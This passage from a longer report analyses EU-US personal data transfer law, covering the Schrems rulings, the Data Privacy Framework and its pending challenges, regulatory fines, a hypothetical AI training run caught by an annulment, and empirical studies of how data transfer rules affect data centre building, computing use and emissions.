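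The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the decision on 6 October 2015, in the case now known as Schrems I. Its press release, *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), sets out the reasoning. The Commission had examined only the scheme and had not found that American law itself gave Europeans equivalent protection. The scheme's principles bound companies but not public authorities, and companies had to disregard those principles whenever they conflicted with national security requirements. The court held that giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. It also objected that Europeans had no legal means of seeing, correcting or erasing their data.

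The court added that national regulators must investigate complaints about transfers even when an adequacy decision covers those transfers. Only the Court of Justice can annul the decision, but a regulator or complainant can start a case in a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. One user's complaint can therefore lead to the annulment of a decision that thousands of companies rely on.

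Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in July 2016. The American government gave written assurances about the limits on surveillance and appointed an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. Schrems challenged Facebook's transfers again, and in Schrems II, on 16 July 2020, the court annulled Privacy Shield too. It found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans could not enforce the limits on them in court. The ombudsperson did not solve this, because the office was not independent enough and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

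In *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland and Maximillian Schrems* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union also upheld standard contractual clauses. It gave companies no time to adapt, reasoning that the exceptions in Article 49 would prevent a legal vacuum. Those exceptions rarely suit AI training.

### What the Data Privacy Framework changed

The United States responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which requires intelligence agencies to collect only data that is necessary and proportionate for a list of objectives. It also provides for a Data Protection Review Court. A European who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain through a national regulator. An official in the American intelligence community investigates, and the complainant can then ask the court to review the case. The court's decisions bind the agencies, but the complainant never learns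 whether there was any surveillance.

The Commission adopted the current adequacy decision for the United States on this basis in July 2023. Exporters had been without one for nearly three years, and had also gone nine months without one in 2015 and 2016. In total, they had no general adequacy decision for about a third of the time between Schrems I and December 2026.

The new arrangement does more than Privacy Shield to address both problems the court identified in 2020. Its weakness is that the review court is based on an executive order and a Justice Department regulation, not a law passed by Congress. Christakis, Propp and Swire write in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that a law would have faced difficulties too. American courts often require people to prove a concrete injury before they can sue, which is hard for someone who does not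 know whether an agency has their data.

### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the new decision. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. EU Law Analysis (2025) explains that Latombe also had to show that the decision affected him directly, because he had sued in an EU court instead of starting in a national one. The General Court ruled on his arguments without deciding whether he had shown this.

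Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent.
- The review court is not a tribunal "previously established by law", as the EU Charter requires, because the executive created it.
- American agencies can collect data in bulk without advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. The General Court had held that review afterwards was enough.
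- The president can secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk.

All four concern government access to data, the same issue that ended the two earlier arrangements. The Court of Justice could still dismiss the appeal because the decision does not affect Latombe directly, which would leave the main questions open for someone else to raise.

Companies may get an early hint of the outcome if one of the court's advocates general, who advise the judges, publishes an opinion first. In a discussion published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, Joe Jones warned that judges in transfer cases have gone against such opinions. In Schrems II, the court ruled on Privacy Shield although the advocate general had advised it not to. In Schrems I, however, it followed the advocate general's recommendation to annul Safe Harbor.

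The General Court judged the 2023 decision on the facts at the time the Commission adopted it, and much has changed in Washington since then.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the promises companies make under the Data Privacy Framework. A 1914 law allowed the president to remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may remove commissioners without giving a reason.

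This is a problem for the adequacy decision because the GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether a country has an independent supervisory authority. On 31 July, EDPB chair Talus (2026) pointed out to the Commission in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* that its decision cites the old limits on removing FTC commissioners, and asked it to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework.

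Max Noll takes a firmer position in Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), concluding that adequacy requires an independent authority and that the FTC no longer qualifies as one. He reasons that a third country must offer essentially equivalent protection, and that in 2010 the Court of Justice required data protection authorities in Germany to be independent of government even if they supervised only private organisations. He suggests that the president could issue an executive order restoring the independence of at least the part of the FTC that protects European data, but thinks this unlikely.

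The campaign group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the whole framework has collapsed. The group counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. It also says the review court has the same problem, because the court is part of the executive branch and its independence depends on an order that Trump could change at any moment.

Christakis and his co-authors disagree in the case of the review court, for three reasons. The Supreme Court objected to Congress limiting the president's power, but here the executive limited its own power. The justices expressly left open whether the ruling applies to adjudicators such as tax court judges. They also left in place older rulings that allow lower-ranking officials to be protected from dismissal. In a 1974 case about the Watergate special prosecutor, the Supreme Court held that a regulation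 of this kind binds the executive while it remains in force.

Christakis and colleagues have a stake in the argument, since they helped make the case in 2022 for creating the review court without a statute. Their reading of Slaughter is persuasive on whether the judges still have legal protection, but they say much less about how long that protection will last. The executive can repeal the regulation through the proper procedure, and a president can revoke an executive order. Noll adds that Trump has already removed the Democratic members of the intelligence oversight bodies, who say their removal violated the order.

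Officials from both sides defended the framework in November 2026, as Duball reported. Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the US Department of Commerce, said the FTC's commissioners can and must still enforce companies' promises. He said few complaints reach the FTC because they go first to the company, then to an independent complaints body and possibly to arbitration. His points reasonably address the worry that enforcement will stop, but they do not make the FTC independent. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said its assessment was continuing. She said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework and does not affect standard contractual clauses or the other transfer tools.

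noyb has not yet brought its own case. In March 2026 Schrems said he would decide after the ruling on Latombe's appeal, according to MLex (2026). After Slaughter, noyb told the Commission that it would sue within weeks if nothing happened, as PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt* reports, but it had not filed anything by 19 November. A case that starts in a national court could also take years. Schrems II took more than four and a half years from his revised complaint to the judgment.

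The Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal by early December 2026, so the framework was still in force. If the court annulled the adequacy decision only because the FTC lacks independence, most exporters could probably switch to standard contractual clauses, which the exporter's own regulator in Europe supervises. If Latombe won on surveillance, the clauses would have the same problem as the framework, because a contract cannot stop an intelligence agency from collecting data. His appeal is therefore more dangerous than the dispute over the FTC's independence, which has attracted most of the attention in 2026.

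### What regulators have punished

Standard contractual clauses have failed before, even for a company with a large legal team. After Schrems II, Meta used them along with extra safeguards to keep sending Facebook users' data to the United States. In May 2023 the Irish regulator found that these measures did not make up for the gaps in American law. The regulator had not wanted to impose a fine, but the EDPB overruled it.

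| Company and year | Conduct | Fine | Order | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Kept sending Facebook users' data to the US after Schrems II | €1.2 billion | Suspend transfers within five months, and stop unlawfully processing or storing the data in the US within six | Meta challenged the decision in court |
| Uber, 2024 | Sent drivers' data to the US for over two years without a valid transfer tool | €290 million | None, as Uber had already joined the Data Privacy Framework | Uber said it would contest the fine |
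| TikTok, 2025 | Let staff in China access European users' data | €530 million | Comply within six months or suspend transfers to China | Irish High Court upheld the findings in June 2026, with the amount still in dispute |

Meta never had to carry out the suspension, because the Data Privacy Framework took effect in July 2023, three months before the deadline. The regulator had ordered the suspension almost three years after Schrems II. At that pace, a ten-week training run would end long before a regulator acted, but the company would still be liable for it.

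Uber's case shows how an exporter can end up with no usable legal tool for a transfer. In August 2021 Uber removed the standard contractual clauses from the agreement between its Dutch and American companies. The Commission had said that its new clauses were not meant for recipients that the GDPR already covers directly, as it covered Uber's American parent. The Dutch regulator held that sending the data was still a transfer and needed a valid tool. The data included drivers' locations, identity documents and payment details, and in some cases criminal and medical records.

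Both cases against American companies concern the years between Privacy Shield and its replacement. Joining the new framework ended Uber's violation and let Meta continue its transfers, so both companies could face the same problem again if the framework ends.

TikTok's case matters more to engineers because it concerned remote access. TikTok had told the regulator that it kept European users' data on servers outside China and that staff in China accessed it remotely. Making data available in this way counts as a transfer, so TikTok had to show that the data those employees could see had protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. In its own assessment, TikTok had identified Chinese laws, including those on counter-terrorism and espionage, that differ materially from EU standards, but the regulator found that the company had not properly addressed the risk of access under those laws.

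Moving the servers to Ireland or Norway would not have solved this while the same employees could still log in. A company can also be wrong about where its data is stored. In April 2025 TikTok told the regulator that it had found some European data on servers in China, contrary to its earlier statements, and the regulator opened a second inquiry that July.

### American cloud regions in Europe

Using an American company's cloud region in Frankfurt or Stockholm avoids Chapter V if the data stays in the EEA and nobody outside it has access, so annulling an adequacy decision would not make the arrangement unlawful. But the data would still be within reach of American authorities.

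Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails it stored in Dublin. Under the act, investigators with a warrant or other legal order can require cloud and communications companies under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. An American parent company may therefore have to hand over files it can obtain from its Swedish subsidiary. The act is aimed at particular investigations and does not authorise bulk surveillance.

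The provider could then face conflicting duties. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, EU countries may recognise or enforce a foreign order to hand over personal data only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. In 2019 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor concluded that companies subject to EU law generally cannot rely on a CLOUD Act order alone to justify disclosing personal data, except in rare cases such as a life-threatening emergency. The EDPB's later guidelines on Article 48 require both a lawful basis for the disclosure and a valid transfer route under Chapter V.

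People outside the companies cannot easily tell how often American authorities obtain European business customers' data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's agreement, but said that this had not happened.

Storing a dataset at an American-owned site in Stockholm rather than one in Virginia still makes a large legal difference. In Virginia, the whole dataset depends on a legal transfer route from the day it arrives. At the Stockholm site, only remote access from outside the EEA depends on such a route, although an order for particular records might lead to an unlawful transfer.

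### If the court annuls the decision during a run

Suppose a Frankfurt insurer trains a fraud-detection model on its customers' claims, using processors rented from a Virginia cloud company that participates in the Data Privacy Framework. Five weeks into the ten-week run, the Court of Justice annuls the adequacy decision underlying the framework.

The insurer first has to find out why the court objected. If the only problem was the FTC's lack of independence, the insurer can probably keep sending data under standard contractual clauses, provided it assesses American law and documents the result. Switching could take minutes if it had already signed the clauses and done the assessment, or weeks if not. The executive order's safeguards apply to data sent under any transfer tool, so they would still count in the assessment.

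If the court objected to surveillance or to the review court, the insurer will probably have to stop its transfers, because the EDPB has found no extra safeguard that works when a cloud company needs unencrypted data. The consequences for the material already in Virginia are only partly settled.

- The dataset: Further uploads need a new legal route immediately. It is unsettled what happens to records that arrived while the decision was in force. When the court declares an EU measure invalid, the ruling normally reaches back to the day the measure took effect, so in theory even the original upload loses its basis. Regulators have not enforced the rule that way. After Schrems I they gave companies until the end of January 2016 to adapt, and Hamburg's regulator later fined three companies at most €11,000 each for failing to switch in time. The Irish case against Meta likewise concerned transfers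 after the 2020 judgment. But continuing to process the old copy in Virginia for five more weeks would be hard to defend, and deleting it is the safer course.
- Backups: The insurer has to find these and have them deleted as well. It might be able to leave a strongly encrypted backup in Virginia if only the insurer has ever held the key. If the cloud company also held it, taking the key away now would not undo any earlier access.
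- Checkpoints: Copying one to Sweden is not a transfer to a third country, whatever the status of its contents. Whether a copy can stay in Virginia depends on the unsettled question of whether it contains personal data. Either way, the insurer cannot use it to continue the run there without the claims records.
- The finished model: The EDPB says that unlawful training can affect a model's later use unless the model is anonymous. It is unsettled whether a breach of the transfer rules alone would have that effect, particularly if only the last few weeks of training were unlawful. This is a good reason to stop promptly and record which checkpoint dates from before the judgment.
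- Later runs: Retraining in Virginia on the same records needs a new route, even if nothing happens to the existing model.

The insurer can move the data and the checkpoint quickly. If it kept the original records in Frankfurt, it can send 50 terabytes to Stockholm at 10 gigabits per second in about 11 hours. The checkpoint, with the training algorithm's saved state, takes up 16 bytes per parameter, or 192 gigabytes in total, and can be sent in less than three minutes.

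Processors are a bigger problem. The insurer has to find another 4,000 at short notice, perhaps at the same time as many other companies that the judgment has forced out of the United States. It may also have to pay for the ones it can no longer use. At €2 per processor-hour, the remaining five weeks cost

4,000 × 35 × 24 × €2 = €6.72 million.

The effect on emissions depends on where it finds space. At the average intensities given earlier, using the last 5 GWh in Sweden rather than the United States would cut emissions by 1,640 tonnes, while using it in Germany would add 60 tonnes.

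The insurer could have limited the damage by signing standard contractual clauses as a fallback, keeping the original dataset in Europe, and copying checkpoints there every day. It could also have timed the run better, because the Court of Justice announces its judgment dates in advance.

### Ten weeks and twenty years

The history of the two annulments gives a very rough idea of the risk over longer periods. By December 2026 the three American decisions had been in force for a total of about 22.6 years, and the court had annulled two of them, or about 0.088 per year. If the risk were constant, the chance of at least one annulment over t years would be

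1 − e^(−0.088 × t).

| Commitment | Length | Chance of an annulment |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 10 weeks | 2% |
| Cloud contract | 3 years | 23% |
| One generation of processors | 5 years | 36% |
| Data centre | 20 years | 83% |

Two annulments are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the risk changes over time. It is probably higher than usual while Latombe's appeal is pending, and Safe Harbor lasted 15 years partly because nobody successfully challenged it sooner. The table also treats every annulment as equally serious, although many transfers could continue under standard contractual clauses if the court objected only to the FTC.

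Even so, the first and last rows would still differ if the rate were far off. The think tank CIPL expects the framework to be robust. That is a reasonable assumption for a single training run with a fallback ready, but a poor one for a building that will operate for twenty years, since the court annulled Privacy Shield after four years.

After an annulment, an operator in Virginia could still rent its machines to customers with American data or no personal data, so the annulment would mainly hurt the European customers who have to leave. The operator would carry most of the risk only if it had built the site mainly for training on European records. It could avoid that risk by building in Sweden or reduce it by building in Switzerland.

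## What similar laws elsewhere have done to where computing is built

A company that expects to train on European records for twenty years has a good legal reason to build in Europe. Researchers cannot tell from the GDPR alone how often companies act on such reasons, because thirty countries apply the same law and most began applying it on the same day. Other countries have tightened their data transfer rules at different times, so researchers can compare what companies built before and after each change.

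### How typical the GDPR is

Many governments have copied the GDPR. CEPA, a think tank, says they did so partly because they share Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing to and from Europe. In December 2024, for example, Albania's parliament passed a law that explicitly follows the GDPR.

*172 countries with data privacy laws* (Greenleaf, 2025) counts every country that had enacted such a law by March 2025, starting with Sweden in 1973. Researchers sometimes use 172 as the number of countries that restrict data transfers, but it is probably too high, since a privacy law may not limit sending data abroad. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey) gives a lower figure because it counts only laws in force.

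These laws differ greatly in strictness. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) uses a seven-level scale based on a classification in the OECD paper *Trade and Cross-Border Data Flows* (Casalini and López González, 2019).

| Level | What the law requires for a transfer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | United States, Afghanistan |
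| 1 | Nothing in advance, but the exporter is liable for misuse abroad | Canada, India |
| 2 | The exporter judges whether the destination is safe, or relies on consent or a contract | Australia, South Africa, Mexico |
| 3 | A public authority approves destinations, and exporters need clauses or consent for the rest | Japan, Nigeria |
| 4 | As level 3, but the exporter stays responsible for how the recipient treats the data | EU, United Kingdom |
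| 5 | A regulator authorises each transfer, except to approved countries | Russia, Saudi Arabia |
| 6 | A regulator authorises every transfer, or the data has to stay in the country | China, Egypt |

The GDPR is a fair guide to the laws at level 4 but a poor one to those at the lowest and highest levels. The top level also combines laws that only require a copy of the data to stay in the country with laws that forbid transfers. López-González (2021), in *Trade and cross-border data flows*, points out that a duty to store data at home does not always forbid sending it abroad. If a law only requires a copy to stay, a company can train on another copy in Sweden, but if the law forbids transfers, the company has to train at home.

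*The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025) reports nearly 100 localisation measures in about 40 countries by early 2023.

### China, India, Russia and the United States

The table compares the GDPR with four other sets of rules.

| Rules | Data covered | Who decides on a transfer | Must a copy stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data | The exporter, using the legal routes in Chapter V | No |
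| China | Personal data and "important data" | The internet regulator for large or sensitive transfers | Yes, for critical infrastructure operators and some very large data holders |
| India | Digital personal data | The exporter, unless the government has restricted the country | Not in general, but some sectors have their own limits |
| Russia | Personal data | The exporter, after notifying a regulator that can forbid the transfer | Yes, for Russian citizens' data |
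| US bulk-data rule | Large sets of sensitive data about Americans, and government-related data | The Justice Department's rule bans some deals and sets conditions for others | No |

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives companies several ways to send personal data abroad, all controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company can pass a security assessment, get a certificate or use the regulator's standard contract. Kässi and Lehdonvirta note that the law also requires individual consent.

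That description now overstates the limits on small transfers. CERRE reported that China wanted to ease its rules, and in March 2024 the regulator exempted companies that send ordinary personal data about fewer than 100,000 people a year, unless they operate critical infrastructure. A company still needs the security assessment if it sends data about more than a million people, or more than 10,000 if the data is sensitive. A Shanghai hospital group would therefore need official approval to send 50,000 patients' records to Norway to train a model.

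India took nearly the opposite approach. Its 2023 act lets companies send personal data to any country the government has not restricted, although CERRE notes that separate limits for particular sectors still apply. IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* describes new rules that bring the act into force and let the government name kinds of data that the most important data holders may not send abroad. India could therefore become much stricter without a new act.

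Russia requires companies to store its citizens' data in databases on Russian territory. Companies may also send the data abroad, but they have to notify the regulator first.

The American rule restricts transfers by destination. It bans or restricts deals that would give "countries of concern" access to the data (Shepherd, Price and colleagues, 2025, *US imposes restrictions on certain transactions involving sensitive personal data*). In 2025 these included China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. For health data, the rule applies to sets covering more than 10,000 Americans, even if anonymised. An American hospital group could send such a set to a Swedish cloud company without breaking this rule, but would have to meet strict security requirements to use a Chinese one.

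The seven-level scale does not account for this rule. Kässi and Lehdonvirta classify each country by its main privacy law, and they put the United States at level 0 because the 1974 law they use for it covers only federal agencies.

### What the GDPR leaves out

A company that trains on satellite images, chip designs or readings from wind turbines may not be using personal data. If it isn't, it could send the data from Hamburg to any country under the GDPR. In China, the same company might need a security assessment before sending the data abroad if the authorities considered it important to national security or the economy.

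In *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data*, López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz identify 124 such measures, report a fivefold increase over the past decade, and judge that over half are likely to hinder trade. Some measures promote or require sharing data across borders, and others prohibit it.

National security rules also work differently from the GDPR. Under the GDPR, an exporter can often make a transfer lawful by better protecting the people in the data. Such protection does not help if a government objects that a rival country would learn something useful from the data as a whole. The American rule's treatment of anonymised data follows this logic.

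Evidence about the GDPR and laws modelled on it is of little use for judging a Chinese or American national security rule. It is more useful for testing the claim by CIPL, an industry-funded think tank, that strict conditions on personal data amount to localisation in practice.

### Counting data centres in 158 countries

Kässi and Lehdonvirta carried out the broadest test so far. Their study uses records of real buildings, unlike most of the relocation studies described earlier. They used a commercial property database from S&P Global to count data centre openings, minus closures, in 158 countries for each year from 2010 to 2024. The database covers large companies well but may miss small local operators and government facilities.

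The researchers classified the laws by giving the full texts to Claude, Anthropic's language model, with detailed instructions and examples. A human reviewer classified a random sample of 20 laws and agreed with the model on all of them. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the model gave the same answer on whether a law was at level 4 or above in at least 86% of cases.

Under this method, a country counts as having tightened its rules in the first year it reaches level 4, and 71 countries had done so by the end of 2024. The method misses later moves from level 4 to level 6, as well as minor amendments. These omissions may become a bigger limitation, because Greenleaf concludes in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones.

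Their method is an event study, which compares changes in countries that adopt a law with changes in countries that have not. The basic equation is

new data centres = country effect + year effect + β × law + error,

where "law" is 1 once a country has reached level 4 and 0 before that. The country effect allows for lasting differences, such as Germany having more data centres than Malta. The year effect allows for worldwide changes, such as a boom in cloud computing. β is the average number of extra data centres a year after adoption.

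Suppose a country opened two data centres per year before its law and five per year afterwards, while similar countries without such a law went from two per year to four. Openings rose by three in the first country and by two in the others, so under this method the law's estimated effect is one extra data centre per year.

Countries adopted their laws in different years, which can distort a simple version of this calculation. A country that changed its law in 2012 may still be reacting in 2018, so it is a bad comparison for one that changed its law that year. Kässi and Lehdonvirta compare adopters only with countries that had not yet adopted a strict law or never did.

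### How much building followed the laws

Across all countries, tightening the law was followed by 0.68 more data centres a year. That is 21% above the adopters' earlier average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 fewer data centres a year to 2.6 more, so the estimate can't be distinguished from zero.

The researchers then divide the countries into two halves in three different ways. One is by how close each economy is to final consumers, meaning how much of its work goes into goods and services that people buy directly, such as retail. The researchers assume that companies in these industries handle more personal data than companies in industries like mining or steelmaking.

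| Group | Extra data centres a year | Change from earlier average | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 0.68 | +21% | Not significant |
| Close to final consumers | 1.33 | +33% | Significant at 5% |
| Far from final consumers | 0.08 | +3% | Not significant |
| High GDP | 1.05 | +22% | Significant at 10% only |
| Low GDP | 0.01 | Earlier average almost zero | Not significant |
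| Large population | 1.12 | +24% | Not significant |
| Small population | 0.14 | +20% | Not significant |

The richer half of the world got nearly all the new data centres that the laws may have led to. Poorer countries gained almost none, although companies there had similar legal duties.

The consumer-economy result is weaker than it looks, because testing six groups makes it more likely that at least one will show a strong result by chance. If the law had no effect, the probability of a result at least this strong would be 4.6% for that group alone, and 18% after correcting for the six tests. For rich countries, the correction raises the probability from 9% to 32%. Neither corrected result is statistically significant by the usual standards.

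Both results become strong again when Kässi and Lehdonvirta limit the influence of extreme years by capping each country's yearly figure at its own 95th percentile. The corrected probabilities fall to 0.1% for consumer economies and 0.7% for rich ones. They reasonably conclude that a few extreme years were hiding a regular pattern. But with about fifteen years of data, the cap mainly lowers each country's single busiest year, which might be when a company opened a large group of AI data centres. The capped result is therefore better evidence about ordinary years than about building booms.

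They also looked at electrical capacity, using a second S&P database. In consumer economies, yearly additions rose by 78.7 megawatts from an earlier average of 17.3. This result deserves less trust than the count of buildings, because it would mean that yearly additions grew more than fivefold while the number of new sites rose by only a third. The database also records each site's latest known capacity, not its capacity when it opened, so later expansions count towards the opening year.

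Kässi and Lehdonvirta make a rough calculation by subtracting the estimated effect of the stricter laws from the actual number of data centres. They find that without the laws, the adopting countries would have had 15% fewer data centres, or 22% fewer in the consumer economies. The 15% figure should carry little weight because it is based on the overall estimate, which could be zero.

### Whether the laws caused it

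According to López-González, governments limit data transfers to protect privacy, national security and data security, to give regulators access to records, and to develop a domestic digital industry. A government with the last aim may also offer tax breaks or cheap land, which could attract data centres even without the law.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested whether general support for data centres explained the results by looking at cryptocurrency mines, which are data centres that also need power and land but do not process personal data. If it did, mines should have multiplied as well, but they did not. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, since a government that wants cloud companies may not want crypto miners.

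Other tests also suggest that the law was the cause. Before the laws changed, openings followed similar trends in the countries that later adopted them and in those that did not. The estimated effect grew as the researchers raised the strictness threshold from level 3 to level 4 and then to level 5, although few countries reached level 5. Controlling for the quality of courts and regulators made almost no difference, and two other statistical methods gave similar estimates.

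The check on neighbouring countries is less convincing. If a law drove data centres across a border, the method could count the move as new building. The researchers therefore counted openings in the rest of each adopter's region and found no change around the date of the adopter's law. They say this would have caught investment moving from Germany to Ireland or Finland because all three are in one region. But they also say that their regions follow the United Nations' scheme, which puts Germany in Western Europe and the other two in Northern Europe, so the test could have missed a shift from Frankfurt to Dublin.

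They consider moves between continents unlikely because data centres have to be close to their users to respond quickly. Websites and payment systems need that proximity, but AI training can run almost anywhere.

### One law for a whole bloc

A more basic problem is that the study treats each EU country as a separate adopter whose law encourages building at home. The GDPR gives a German company no legal reason to prefer Germany to Sweden or Ireland, so if the law brought computing back from America, the new data centre could be anywhere in the EEA.

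If German data went to a new site in Ireland, the study would attribute the site to Ireland's adoption of the GDPR and show no effect in Germany. The estimates by country could therefore miss much of what happened, even if the average across Europe was right.

The GDPR also took effect in all 27 EU countries on the same day, so they are not independent tests. Anything else that raised or lowered building across Europe around that time would affect many of the results at once. The study's margins of error are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if each country were a separate case. If the EU counted as one adopter, the study would have 45 adopters instead of 71.

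Comparing the whole EEA with the rest of the world would be a better test of the GDPR, but it would provide only one case. Countries that adopted their own laws, such as Brazil, are more informative. Brazil's law sets conditions on transfers but has no general requirement to store data in the country. *Data Centers* (2026) argues that domestic data centres can still make compliance easier, because companies need fewer transfers. Kässi and Lehdonvirta set out to measure this effect.

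### A model of computing that has to stay at home

Strict rules make computing more expensive, so companies may do less of it overall, but they may also do more of it domestically. Kässi and Lehdonvirta built a simple economic model to show how both can happen at once.

In the model, a company buys computing at home for a price pL per unit or abroad for pR. The law forces a share ω of its computing to stay at home. If computing at home is no more expensive, the company already does everything there and the law changes nothing. If it is more expensive, the company does only the required share at home, and its average price is

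p = pR + (pL − pR) × ω.

The company then chooses how much computing to buy. Output grows with computing raised to the power α, which is less than 1, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. The most profitable amount is proportional to

(1 / p)^(1 / (1 − α)).

Suppose computing costs 1 per unit abroad and 1.3 at home, and α is 0.5, so the amount of computing is proportional to 1/p², where p is the average price. If a new law raises the share of computing that must stay at home from 0.2 to 0.5, the average price rises from 1.06 to 1.15, and total computing falls to (1.06 / 1.15)², or 85% of what it was.

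| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Share that has to stay at home | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average price per unit | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Total computing | 100 | 85 |
| Computing at home | 20 | 42.5 |
| Computing abroad | 80 | 42.5 |

Total computing falls by about 15%, but domestic computing more than doubles. A country could therefore gain data centres even as its companies become less productive.

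This happens only if the price gap is not too large. A stricter law raises computing at home as long as

pR × (1 − α + α × ω) > α × ω × pL.

In the example, the law already forces half of all computing to stay at home. If computing at home cost more than three times as much as abroad, tightening the law further would make companies cut back so much that even domestic computing would fall.

A cost gap of 30% is plausible for some places. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) estimates that data centres pay 13–33% more for electricity and 40–54% more for construction in places where they must wait for a grid connection than in places without such delays. In its simulations, building abroad cuts construction costs by about 45% and energy costs by 17–20%, but these savings depend on governments removing barriers to data flows.

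The model also implies that a law should lead to more building where computing at home is cheaper. Kässi and Lehdonvirta had no direct measure of that price, so they used each country's electricity generation in 2010 as a proxy. Openings rose more in countries that generated more electricity. Those countries also tend to be rich, so the result may reflect the size of their markets instead of cheap power.

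The model leaves out some important costs, such as the buildings, staff and compliance that a company has to pay for in each country where it keeps data. It includes a fixed cost for computing at home but assumes that no company closes or leaves the market because of it. In reality, a small country with expensive power might end up with a strict law and no new data centres. Kässi and Lehdonvirta accept that governments may still think such laws worth the cost as insurance against dependence on foreign companies, the sovereignty argument discussed earlier.

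### What the model implies for emissions

Kässi and Lehdonvirta did not study emissions. Their model can be extended by assuming that each unit of computing uses one kilowatt-hour wherever it runs. Emissions are then

total computing × [ω × carbon intensity at home + (1 − ω) × carbon intensity abroad].

The figures below apply this to the example above. They are illustrative calculations, not findings from the study.

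| Intensity at home | Intensity abroad | Emissions before | Emissions after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 g | 50 g | 16.0 kg | 27.6 kg | +73% |
| 400 g | 400 g | 40.0 kg | 34.0 kg | −15% |
| 50 g | 400 g | 33.0 kg | 19.1 kg | −42% |

The same law can therefore raise emissions by 73% or cut them by 42%, depending only on how carbon-intensive the grids at home and abroad are. If the grids are equally clean, emissions fall by 15% because companies do less computing. In this example, emissions rise only if the home grid is at least 1.67 times as carbon-intensive as the one abroad.

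In the earlier table of grids, India's average carbon intensity is about 1.9 times that of the United States. A law that moved computing work from the United States to India in these proportions would raise emissions by about 5%. A similar national law in Sweden that brought work back from the United States would cut them by about 43%.

For the GDPR, "home" means the whole EEA, so companies can choose which member country to bring the work back to, which a Polish localisation law would not allow. The effect on emissions depends on that choice. If they choose Norway or Sweden, the last row of the table is a reasonable guide. If they choose Poland, emissions could rise or fall, depending on where the work was done before.

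These figures use average rather than marginal intensities, and they leave out emissions from building data centres and making servers. A strict law could increase those emissions, because companies that split their work between more countries may need more spare machines.

### How European firms changed their computing

Kässi and Lehdonvirta's study counts only what companies built, so it does not show whether they used less computing. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues measured computing use directly in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), with records from one of the world's largest cloud companies. The records show how many gigabytes each customer stored and how many core-hours of computing it used. A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour.

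The study compared European firms with American firms in the same industry that had used similar amounts of cloud computing before the GDPR. The main sample runs from July 2015 to March 2020. It includes about 16,000 firms in each group for storage, and about 9,000 European and 10,000 American firms for computing. The two groups followed similar trends before the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

| Change relative to American firms | First year of the GDPR | Second year |
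|---|---|---|
| Data stored | −12.9% | −25.7% |
| Computing used | −7.8% | −15.4% |
| Data stored per unit of computing | −7.2% | −13.1% |

The paper's percentages are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate the falls. The correct figures for the second year are about 23% for storage and 14% for computing. These falls are relative to American firms, so European firms did not necessarily delete data. Their storage could have kept growing, but more slowly.

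To test whether firms had just moved to another cloud company or to their own machines, Demirer and colleagues looked separately at firms that used only this cloud company and at start-ups, which rarely own servers. Both groups showed similar results. European cloud prices also had not risen relative to American ones.

They then estimated that the firms behaved as if the GDPR had made storing and using data 22.4% more expensive. The estimated rise in total production costs was much smaller, about 0.1% for manufacturers and 0.6% for software firms, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. Firms could not easily replace data with more computing, so they reduced both.

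The fall of about 15% in computing matches the worked example only by coincidence. The example's prices were invented, and Demirer and colleagues measured the effect of the GDPR as a whole, including the many duties that cost money wherever the data is.

The transfer rules may have had very little to do with the result. Demirer and colleagues left out firms that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic before the GDPR, partly because the law might cover only some of their data. The European firms in the sample therefore kept all the data they had with this cloud company in Europe from the start. The sample excludes the firms most likely to move work because of Chapter V, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot study how multinationals moved data between countries.

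### AI training in these studies

Neither study measures AI training directly. Demirer and colleagues' main sample ends in March 2020, before companies began training today's large language models, and their records count core-hours without showing whether customers used them for training or for other work, such as payroll.

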